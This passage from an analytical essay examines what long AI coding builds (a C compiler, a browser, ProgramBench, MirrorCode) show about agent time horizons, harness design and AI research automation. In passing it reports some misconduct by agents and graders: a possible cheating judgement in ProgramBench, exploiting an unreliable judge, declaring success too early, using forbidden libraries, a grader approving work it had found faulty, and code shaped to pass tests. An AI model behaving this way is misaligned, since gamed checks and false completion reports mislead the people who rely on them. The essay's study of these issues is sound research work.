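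They probably stopped so early because they had no visible tests. In MirrorCode, an agent whose program fails 300 visible tests has clear evidence that it should keep going. In ProgramBench, the agent can still compare its program with the original, but it has to come up with the inputs itself and may never try the option that its program handles wrongly. In the simple model, visible tests also raise r.

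Some models hardly used the checks they had. GPT-5.4 issued a median of only 17 commands per program and typically wrote almost all of its code in one go. In about 40% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued a median of 868 commands and revised its files far more often. Persistent checking helps, but it doesn't make up for a weaker model. Sonnet came close to a full solution less often than Opus 4.7 did, even though it cost seven times as much.

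The settings differed as well. Yang and colleagues used each company's default settings, and GPT-5.5 solved its first task at higher ones.

Some ProgramBench tasks may also be unfair, because the agents that wrote the tests could read the original source code, which was hidden from the agents that rebuilt the programs. Yang and colleagues answer that an agent can discover any behaviour in the tests by running the original program with the same command. They checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command or option. But a program like FFmpeg accepts so many combinations of files and options that an agent could easily fail to try the right one. Vetto examined the published tasks, found problems with their fairness and the quality of their tests, and built 50 new tasks with more human review. Vetto sells task-building services, so it has an interest in finding faults,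 but the problem it describes is real for any test generated automatically from code the agent can't see.

ProgramBench's zero result is therefore weak evidence that agents can't rebuild programs. The gap more strongly suggests that success depends on how much agents can check their work and how long they persist. A cleaner experiment would run one model twice on the same programs, with the same budget and settings, and make the tests visible only in the first run.

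### Almost finished programs

Both benchmarks count a program as a failure if it fails a single test, so scores jump suddenly as models improve. If a program has 770 tests and passes each one independently, it needs a pass rate of about 99.9% on each test to have an even chance of passing them all. A model with a pass rate of 95% or even 99% will almost never finish a program, so its score will stay near zero.

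The same effect appears in a benchmark of web applications. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes how Replit, whose customers build software by instructing an agent, tests the models it uses. The benchmark has 17 products, each built up through a series of feature requests, with 241 across all products. Another agent then opens each finished product in a browser and works through a list of test plans as a user would. The product passes only if every plan succeeds.

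The three best models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. There are 544 plans, an average of 32 per product. If each plan failed independently 2% of the time, about 52% of products would pass all their plans. The actual figure is a little higher, which suggests that failures cluster in the same products.

Over three releases, one family of models went from 3% to 53% of products working on the first attempt, while the cost of a build fell by more than half. With 32 independent plans per product, the same rise would follow if the success rate on each plan went from about 90% to 98%. That would cut the error rate to a fifth of what it was, which is a large improvement but much less sudden than the rise in working products. A forecaster who extrapolated from the all-or-nothing score alone would see almost no progress for a long time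 and then a leap.

Scores based on the share of tests passed can instead overstate how much of a program works, as Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *NL2Repo-Pro*, a benchmark of 150 software libraries with a median of 74,000 lines. Many tests can exercise the same easy feature, and one failed test may reveal that a central feature is missing.

More recent models do well on work that resembles the ports. Vals AI tests models on translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, to Java, or between modern languages, without changing the programs' behaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7% at about $44 per test, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5% at about $61.

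### Code quality

Tests of a program's output don't measure whether people can understand and extend its code. ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild existing programs, shows what they write when nobody scores the design. Yang and colleagues compared the originals with the rebuilt versions that passed at least three-quarters of the tests. The agents' versions had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, against 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. The four models they examined most closely wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the human programmers had, and those functions were longer.

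Some of this is a matter of taste, and some of the missing code probably belongs to features that the agents never built. A short program in a single file can also be fine if nobody will need to change it. But a company that maintains a product for years needs code that its engineers (or its agents) can safely change. The tests also didn't measure speed or memory use, so an agent could pass with a program far slower than the original.

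Several benchmarks try to score design as well as function. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells coding agents. It requires solutions to difficult tasks to meet the standards of high-quality production code. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5 with a score of 0.463. That score combines function and design, so without a separate score for function alone, we can't tell how many of the failures came from poor design.

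The same model did much better on the *Senior Engineer Benchmark* from Every, a media and software company. The benchmark awards points for qualities an experienced engineer would look for. The largest published part of the rubric gives 25 points for evidence that no features have gone missing, for keeping the tests that guard against past failures, and for honestly documenting any gaps. Fable 5 earned 24 of these points, while the three other entries earned between 7 and 14. Overall, Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100 and the others scored between 33.5 and 63. The reference score for a human senior engineer is 96.

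These two results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that agents can produce working code but not good code. Fable 5 came close to the human reference on Every's rubric. But the rubric is itself a kind of check, and two AI graders applied it to at least one of the entries. Whoever writes a rubric detailed enough to award points for good engineering has already done much of the hard judging.

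Work inside existing companies appears to be harder. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from private code licensed from companies, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers between systems. Models can't have memorised this code, and they have to work out each company's rules. Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 31 of 80 runs (38.8%). With only ten tasks, a different selection could easily have given a different figure.

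### Work without ready-made checks

A sceptic can accept that agents rebuild programs well and still think this is weak evidence about when AI will automate research, because long builds depend on the checks. In the simple model, an agent that can work for 3,500 steps with good checks manages only 35 without them. Researchers seldom have a reference implementation for what they are trying to discover, and testing a new idea may take weeks and a large share of a company's chips.

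Training could widen this difference with each generation of models. Companies can train most easily on tasks that a computer can score, so models would improve fastest at the work they already do best. Agents might eventually be able to rebuild any existing program and still be unable to run a research project. In that case, even a build ten times the size of the C compiler would not be a reason to expect automated research sooner.

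The best reply is that people can keep extending the range of work computers can check. A few years ago, a person had to click through a new web application to find out whether it worked. Replit now has an agent do this. Yang and colleagues had agents write hundreds of tests for each of 200 programs. Vetto uses agents to judge whether its tasks are fair and repair the unfair ones, and leaves ambiguous cases to people. If agents can turn a vague request into a detailed specification and good tests, a company can convert much of its ordinary work into the kind of task agents already do well.

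Agents may also need fewer ready-made checks as they improve, because a more skilled agent can catch more mistakes itself by rereading its code, noticing a suspicious result or inventing a test. In ProgramBench, where agents had to invent their own tests, four of the leading models used between 23% and 34% of their actions to try out the original program. Training on tasks that are easy to score could strengthen habits like these, which might then help with tasks that have no score. The ViBench results give this idea some support, because the agents improved quickly on products that Replit judged only after they were finished. The products imitate widely used software, though, so the agents had a good idea of what each one should do.

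The reply is weaker where checking requires judgement. The AI judges in ProgramBench often disagreed about whether an agent had cheated, even though they had a complete record of what it did. A model trained to satisfy an unreliable judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Everyday work at a research organisation is also difficult for AI models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

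Easy checking isn't always enough, either. On Greenblatt's research task, the agents could already check their work easily but lacked good ideas, so a wider range of checks would not have helped them much.

The sceptic and the optimist disagree about how the gap in time horizons between builds and ordinary work at AI companies will change. Greenblatt's estimates imply that time horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on builds, and the simple model can produce a gap that large. If an agent makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of work but catches 99% of them on builds and 50% on ordinary work, it will get 50 times as far on builds.

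If models then made half as many mistakes on everything, both horizons would double and the ratio would stay at 50. The ratio would grow if agents got better at catching mistakes only where they have good tests, and shrink if they learned to notice more of their own mistakes on ordinary work. Naam compared METR's tasks, which a computer can usually score, with internal work at OpenAI and Google. The comparison suggests that a similar gap has been growing, which supports the sceptic's view. But agents can still improve quickly at ordinary work while the gap grows. If the horizon on builds grew eightfold in a year and the ratio doubled, the horizon on ordinary work would have grown fourfold.

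## What length of work a long build demonstrates

Greenblatt puts agents' time horizon on some software at months or years, using a measure that METR developed with tasks of minutes and hours. Extending the measure that far is a problem because a program that would take one person a year to write may consist of thousands of short problems, and agents that can solve those may not be able to solve a single problem that takes a year.

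### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow ones less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is:

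probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

The number b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is one half when t equals h, and 80% when (t / h)^b is one quarter. If the 50% horizon is 4 hours, the 80% horizon is 1 hour with b = 1 and 15 minutes with b = 0.5.

Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. An agent that improves only on the longest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

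METR measures time horizons in human working time, so the figure from the Bun port to compare with them is Sumner's estimate that the work would take three engineers a year, not the 11 days the agents took. Even that estimate isn't directly comparable, because Sumner had in mind engineers who knew the code, while METR times newcomers, who would have taken longer.

GPT-5's results show how much tasks of similar length can differ. It had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

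### Where the measure ran out

METR can place the 50% point accurately only if it has plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Most tasks behind its original measurements took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them 8 hours or longer, but models soon caught up with that one too. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than 8 hours.

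| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The top of the Mythos interval is 6.5 times the bottom. That is 2.7 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the 2025 pace.

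Time horizon estimates depend more on choices in the analysis when few tasks are left that models can't do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

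The trend is also hard to interpret, because a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody has comparable data on the step from 16 hours to 160.

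METR has since added more open-ended tasks to its suite, and some that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR estimated how long these would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

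METR probably estimates how long people would take, rather than measuring it, because measuring is expensive. A working month is about 167 hours, so at $100 an hour, paying three people to each do the same month-long task would cost about $50,000, and a suite needs dozens of tasks. A build avoids most of this expense because the original program and its tests already exist, and someone only has to guess how long a person would need. Builds have therefore become the main evidence about work longer than a few days. By March, Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software such as the C compiler, although the best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours.

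### Long jobs made of short ones

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task by this definition is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that many builds are more like the maths problems. A programmer who has never seen the project could join it for a few days, pick a failing test, run the reference implementation to see what should happen, change the code, and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. Another newcomer could then take over. With enough newcomers, the program would get finished even though none of them ever understood all of it.

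The commenter therefore proposed a second definition of horizon, in which the length of a job is the shortest stint that would let a relay of people complete it, with each person working for only that long. By this definition, the builds that Greenblatt described might be a few days or a week long, even if one person would need a year. The commenter expected such a relay to make a great many mistakes in code the tests didn't cover and to leave code that is hard to maintain, which is roughly how agents' rewrites turn out.

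Carlini's compiler fits this description quite well. Sixteen agents working without a break for two weeks would put in about 5,400 hours, an average of less than three hours for each of the nearly 2,000 sessions. Agents are fast, so in one session an agent may have done what would take a human a day or more, but nothing close to a year's work. In each new session, the agent had to start from the code and whatever notes it found.

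Cotra similarly argues that longer tasks are generally easier to divide among people. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A small browser game that takes a day is a little easier to divide. A month-long project often goes faster with several people, and companies nearly always divide a project that would take one person years. Cotra suspects that very few software tasks take a year of work that can't be divided, as an hour-long bug fix can't. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. This is close to the time one person needs for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but the two could quickly diverge for longer tasks.

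### A compiler and a database

The choice of definition can matter a lot. Suppose an unfinished compiler fails 5,000 tests, and one person could fix all the failures in 2,000 hours, about a working year. Suppose also that a newcomer needs 8 hours to learn enough to be useful.

Suppose a company wants a new kind of distributed database, which spreads its data over many machines and has to stay correct when some of them fail. One person could design and build it in 2,000 hours too. But they would have no older version to copy, and their decisions about how to store data would affect what happens when a machine fails. A newcomer would need 400 hours to understand the design well enough to change it safely.

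If a newcomer spends s hours learning, a stint of T hours adds T − s hours of useful work. The relay as a whole then needs:

total hours = 2,000 × T / (T − s)

| | Compiler (s = 8) | Database (s = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one person | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Relay with 40-hour stints | 2,500 hours | Never finishes |
| Relay with 500-hour stints | About 2,030 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Shortest stint that works | Just over 8 hours | Just over 400 hours |

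The two jobs are equally long by the first definition, but by the second the compiler is about a day long and the database about ten weeks. If an agent finishes the compiler, someone who uses the first definition will think it has a fair chance of finishing the database. Someone who uses the second will expect it to fail, because in their view it has only shown that it can work for a day at a time.

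In a real project, s changes as the code grows, and messy code left by one worker makes the next newcomer's job harder. If s for the compiler rose from 8 hours to 30, a relay with 40-hour stints would need four hours of labour for each useful hour, and if s reached 40, the relay would stop making progress. Poor code quality could therefore limit how large a program agents can build in short sessions. Carlini's agents may have been approaching this limit when their new features kept breaking old ones.

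### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days on the commenter's definition. He objected to the unlimited supply of people, because with enough labour a relay could succeed in absurd ways, for example by trying every possible design. He suggested capping the total at about 100 times the hours the task would normally take. Under that cap, an agent would have a one-week horizon if it had an even chance of matching a team whose members each worked for one week before being replaced.

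His own estimates had assumed a much tighter budget, between 1% and 100% of what people would cost. The commenter accepted this but doubted it made much difference for builds, because dividing a build may waste little labour. In the invented compiler example, 40-hour stints add only 25% to the total, which supports the commenter. The cap of 100 matters only when stints are barely longer than the time it takes to learn the project.

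More importantly, Greenblatt argued that an agent with a short horizon on the new definition can have large effects. An agent with an ordinary one-week horizon has an even chance of completing a week-long task. With a one-week horizon in the relay sense, it could take on a project of many years if newcomers could do it a week at a time. Greenblatt thought such an agent might speed up AI research a lot. A forecaster who accepts the objection and changes "a year" to "a week" therefore shouldn't treat that week as a horizon in METR's sense.

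He also pointed out that agents, unlike human newcomers, are already extremely good at taking in the state of a complicated project if it is clearly documented, and that they may become better than people at leaving notes for one another. In the example, s might fall from 8 hours to a few minutes for the compiler. Whether it would also fall for the database depends on how much of a designer's knowledge can go into notes, and neither Greenblatt nor the commenter offered evidence on that.

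Greenblatt agreed that the new definition may describe AI capabilities better and that it closely matches how people use agents. His own harness mostly divides up tasks. But he found it harder to work out practical effects from the new definition. As an alternative, he suggested keeping the original definition and estimating a separate horizon for each kind of task.

The commenter still took the recent results as evidence for earlier automation. Even a more cautious extrapolation gave about two to four years until AI strictly outperforms people on projects done entirely by computer. The disagreement is more about what AI will be like before then. If the commenter is right, agents will speed up easily divided work much more than other work, they will be weaker at learning on the job, and people will stay closely involved until later.

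### Work that is hard to divide

If long builds show a general ability to do long work, agents should do about as well on a job like the database as on a compiler of the same length, as long as both are equally easy to check. If agents succeed because builds split easily into parts, they should do much worse on the database, and adding more agents should hardly help.

Greenblatt holds a qualified version of the first view. In the post for Redwood Research, he says that distributed systems and software that relies heavily on algorithms are substantially harder to build by repeated small improvements. He adds that building much other software just means doing a large number of separate tasks.

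If agents do well on builds mainly because companies can train them on tasks with automatic scores, similar training should work for any task with a score, including tasks that can't be split into parts. The commenter, however, thought agents succeeded on the longest builds mainly because the work was easy to divide, and so expected less impressive results on work that a large team of newcomers couldn't do.

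The builds can't settle this, because a failing test both lets an agent check its work and marks off a small piece of the project that one agent can do alone. A better experiment would compare pairs of programs that take people equally long to write and have equally thorough tests, but where only one program in each pair divides easily. METR's newest tasks don't separate the two explanations either. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is hard both to split into pieces and to check, so both explanations would predict the failure.

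Dividing work among agents might also explain some of the superexponential growth Greenblatt sees on builds. Cotra imagines that once agents are reliable at 80-hour tasks, manager agents could split a project of any size into 80-hour pieces, assign them and keep careful records, so that the group could make progress on it. The time horizon, measured by how long one person would need for the project, would then rise sharply, even though the longest task a single agent could do had grown at its usual pace.

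Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without seeing the whole might take two months. If planning always took a third of the total time, an agent would need a two-month horizon to manage a six-month project. Dividing the work would then triple the length of project an agent could manage, but would not remove the limit.

### Horizons of months and years

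One of the main researchers behind METR's original time-horizon paper has warned, in a note on METR's website, against speculating about what horizons of months or years would mean. The researcher asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's measurements can't be used to tell, because the tasks were all self-contained and none involved going back and forth with a person, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Researchers who extended the task suite in different but reasonable ways could also find quite different trends.

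Some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon is little help in judging whether an AI is that reliable. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, whereas MirrorCode has 25 programs in total.

The same researcher cautions that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI automates. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated. If each failure takes an engineer twice as long to fix, the engineer saves no time.

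## How much of the result belongs to the human-designed harness

Nicholas Carlini let the agents write the C compiler's code and put most of his effort into the tests, the environment and the feedback they received. If the build succeeded because of that effort, forecasters should give the agents less credit for the result.

### What people supplied

Carlini chose the goal and made a few design decisions, such as what form the compiler should translate a program into before optimising it, but left the rest open.

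The harness kept the agents running with a script of a few lines that started a new session whenever the last one ended. No agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name on it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another.

The tests took far more work. Carlini looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. The tests had to suit the agents, which would spend hours running them if left alone, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

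Carlini gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicated code, two worked on speed, one criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer would, and one wrote documentation.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each could work on a different failing test or program. The kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini wrote a script that randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could compile more of those files with GCC until it found the one causing the failure.

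Suppose the kernel has 1,024 files and the agents' compiler gets 16 of them wrong. An agent that tries 64 random files will get one bad file on average. If there is exactly one, the agent can find it in six more builds by halving the group of suspects each time. Agents with different samples will mostly find different bugs, so Carlini's method let them work in parallel again.

InfoQ's title, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026), is fair because nobody guided the agents within a session, but Carlini kept changing the harness during the project.

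Cursor's browser needed more experiments with the harness. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a series of designs:

| Arrangement of agents | What happened |
|---|---|
| One agent with a long plan | It lost track and declared success far too early |
| Equal agents sharing a task file | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, and they avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt |
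| One executor that planned and managed workers | It had too many duties, stopped starting agents and did work itself |
| Planners, sub-planners and workers | Lin kept this design |

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can give part of its job to sub-planners, which can do the same. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. The design drops the judge from Lin's first post because agents already followed instructions to the end reasonably well.

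Nobody intervened once a run had started, but Lin rewrote the instructions between runs. Agents told to implement web standards spent their time on obscure features. An early version of the browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. The browser was meant to be built from scratch, but the agents used ready-made libraries until Lin listed the forbidden ones. Lin concluded that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

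Greenblatt supplied much less. He told the agents what to pursue, how to measure progress and what infrastructure to use. He spent an hour or two writing this guidance, less than half a percent of the 500 to 2,000 hours of work the agents seemed to have done, though his later reminders took extra time. In his post for Redwood Research, he adds that 15 minutes of human tips every day or so would probably help a lot, because agents often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project.

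### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. People made the hardest judgements in these builds: what to build, what would count as success, and what to do when the agents got stuck.
2. They made many of these judgements for the particular project, often after watching agents fail at it.
3. A successful build is evidence only about the work that the agents did themselves.

Conclusion: the builds do not show that agents can make such judgements.

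The first premise is only partly true of the compiler. Lattner, the compiler engineer who reviewed the code, found from the project's history that the agents had laid out the basic architecture in their first major change. Carlini had specified little of it, so the agents did make large design decisions. But Lattner sees nothing novel in the result, which he compares to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The model had learned from GCC and LLVM, and it reproduced a structure that compiler engineers had worked out over decades, so those engineers deserve some of the credit too.

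Lattner also found design choices that seemed to serve the tests rather than programs in general, and expects the compiler to do poorly outside its test suite. That supports the sceptic, because it means Carlini's choice of tests largely determined what the compiler was good at.

### Is the human contribution small?

One reply is that a harness takes little work to build and can be reused for many projects. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file of tasks. Lin's final harness took much longer to design, but has needed no major changes since.

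Let F be the hours that people spend on the reusable part of a harness, N the number of projects that use it, and v the hours that each project needs for its own goals and tests. Then:

human hours per project = F / N + v

If the one-time work F takes 200 hours and the work repeated for each project, v, takes 40, one project takes 240 hours of human work and fifty projects average 44 hours each. The average never falls below 40, however many projects there are. Carlini's loop and claim files belong to F, while the compiler tests and the GCC script belong mostly to v. The reply is convincing about F but doesn't answer the sceptic's second premise, which is about v.

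Even a small v can matter a lot for milestones that depend on what a company would lose without its people. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of useful work after a person spends two hours choosing the goal and the tests. If that person left, the company could lose all of that work, unless the agents could choose nearly as well. Settling the dispute would require measuring how much worse a build gets when agents make these choices themselves.

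There is some evidence that agents can write their own tests and specifications. Greenblatt argues that agents do so well on this kind of software task largely because they can write a test suite and then improve their program against it. In an engineering post from Anthropic, an engineer asked in one sentence for a program for making retro video games. A planning agent expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features. A second agent built the program, and a third tested it as a user would and graded it. Before each stage, the builder and the grader agreed on what would count as finished.

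The engineer gave the same sentence to a single agent running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its program looked right at first, but the characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent setup produced playable games but cost over 20 times as much. With only one program from each setup, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra spending.

The grading agent had also needed a lot of human help. At first, it would find real faults and then give reasons to approve the work anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, found where its judgement differed from a person's and rewrote its instructions. This put human judgement into a part of the harness that later projects could reuse, so it moved work from v to F in the formula.

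Researchers are also trying to automate harness design. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) says that improving a harness still takes a lot of human expertise in each field, and proposes a loop of agents to do it instead. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes several systems that already change harnesses automatically. It also lists separating the harness's gains from the model's as a task for future research.

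### The same model in different harnesses

MirrorCode shows that a long build does not require elaborate teamwork between agents, at least when the task comes with documentation, tests and a program to copy. Epoch AI ran its agents in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and the scoring tool. When the record of a run grew too long for the model, the harness condensed it. This loop was enough for gotree and for the 19-day run, without a team of planners and workers.

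METR (2026) compared models' time horizons in its own general-purpose harnesses and in two commercial ones. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the data. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant. The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present to respond.

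A larger study shows how easily chance can look like an effect of the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run flipped a median of 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Switching the harness also flipped 13%, and switching the model flipped 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in a minimal harness with only a command line, and 38 in the open-source harness OpenCode.

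There were exceptions, which show that a harness that suits one model can work poorly with another. On a larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses with one Qwen model, probably because it doesn't ask a model to continue when a length limit cuts off its answer. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With a DeepSeek model, however, OpenCode beat the minimal harness by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

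Harnesses differ more reliably in token use than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task differed about fortyfold. Agents in one harness usually stopped when they were stuck, while agents in another more often submitted wrong solutions, which leave more work for whoever checks the results.

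Further engineering does not necessarily improve a harness either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 releases of one harness with the same model. Liu and Han report that scores did not rise significantly, but token use nearly doubled.

### When the harness matters

Most of these tasks are much shorter than the builds. A long build produces more text than a model can take in at once (Carlini's agents read 2 billion tokens in total), so the harness has to select what the model sees.

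*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of a harness for a model limited to 20,480 tokens at a time, about a tenth of what Claude Haiku 4.5 can take in. The first version kept the whole conversation. The second shortened old results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The same changes, unadjusted, also helped three other models. This is good evidence that the models had unused capability, and that people can design such improvements once and reuse them.

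Some parts of a harness become less useful as models improve. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, switched parts on and off for four models. Keeping a written plan helped the weaker models solve more tasks, but with the stronger ones it mainly saved money. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness restart it with a fresh context. Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, even without the restarts.

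When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer who had built the game maker stopped dividing the work into stages, and the building agent still worked coherently for over two hours. But without the planner, the agent built programs with fewer features, and the grader still caught missing features in harder projects. An earlier attempt to simplify the harness all at once had made the results worse.

But stronger models don't always depend less on the harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace had predicted that the harness would matter less for stronger models. On the harder questions, however, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses, more than either weaker Claude model's. That gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault,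 and falls to 14 points if they are counted as failures. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points.

Overall, these studies support the reply on loops, tools and the organisation of agents. Plain versions often do about as well as elaborate ones, and many useful additions work for several models. But the studies don't rebut the sceptic's argument about the judgements that people make for each project, because each comparison kept the task and its final tests the same. If Carlini had replaced Claude Code with a plain loop, the agents would still have had Carlini's compiler tests and the GCC script.

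How much that matters depends on the project. In a port, people have few such judgements left to make. For a new product, Carlini's and Lin's experience suggests that someone would have to keep revising the goals and tests as the agents exposed flaws in them.

### An experiment to divide the credit

Carlini tried successive Claude models on the compiler, which comes close to testing how much the model contributes. But he doesn't say whether he kept the same harness, so improvements to the harness may explain some of the progress.

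A cleaner experiment would use two models, one a year older than the other, and two harnesses, one plain and one elaborate. Each of the four combinations would build the same 20 programs with the same tests and spending limit, and hidden tests would decide which programs worked. The designers of the harnesses should not have seen the programs, or they might build in answers to particular difficulties. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

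| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Newer model | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Changing both the model and the harness adds 10 finished programs. If the harness is changed first, the harness adds 6 and the model adds 4. If the model is changed first, the model adds 8 and the harness adds 2. Neither split is more correct. Averaging the two credits the model with 6 programs and the harness with 4.

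The harness adds 4 fewer programs with the newer model than with the older one. This result is more useful to a forecaster because it suggests that better models may need less of the human design. If the harness had added more with the newer model, that would have suggested that people's work on harnesses becomes more valuable as models improve.

To estimate F and v, the researchers should also log every minute that people spend, with separate totals for the reusable parts of the harness, the goals and tests for each program, and rescues during a run. In a further set of runs, the agents would get only a paragraph describing each program and have to write the specification and tests themselves. If the newer model still finished 11 programs in the elaborate harness, the sceptic's argument would be much weaker for programs of this kind. If it finished 3, the sceptic would be right about the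 most important part of the work.

The experiment would have to be large. One MirrorCode run on gotree cost $251. At that price, building 45 programs once in each of the four combinations would cost about $45,000. With 45 of Liu and Han's tasks, an experiment would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. It would need about 445 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and building that many programs in all four combinations would cost about $450,000 before any repeats. Someone would also have to prepare the 445 programs, more than twice as many as ProgramBench has, and their hidden tests.

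## What AI research requires beyond building to a specification

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of producing a better model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. The long builds are evidence about some of the engineering, but not about the research.

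### Which work resembles the builds

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives examples of AI research work that takes few resources to check and needs no new ideas, and of work that doesn't meet both conditions. The table mostly follows his examples.

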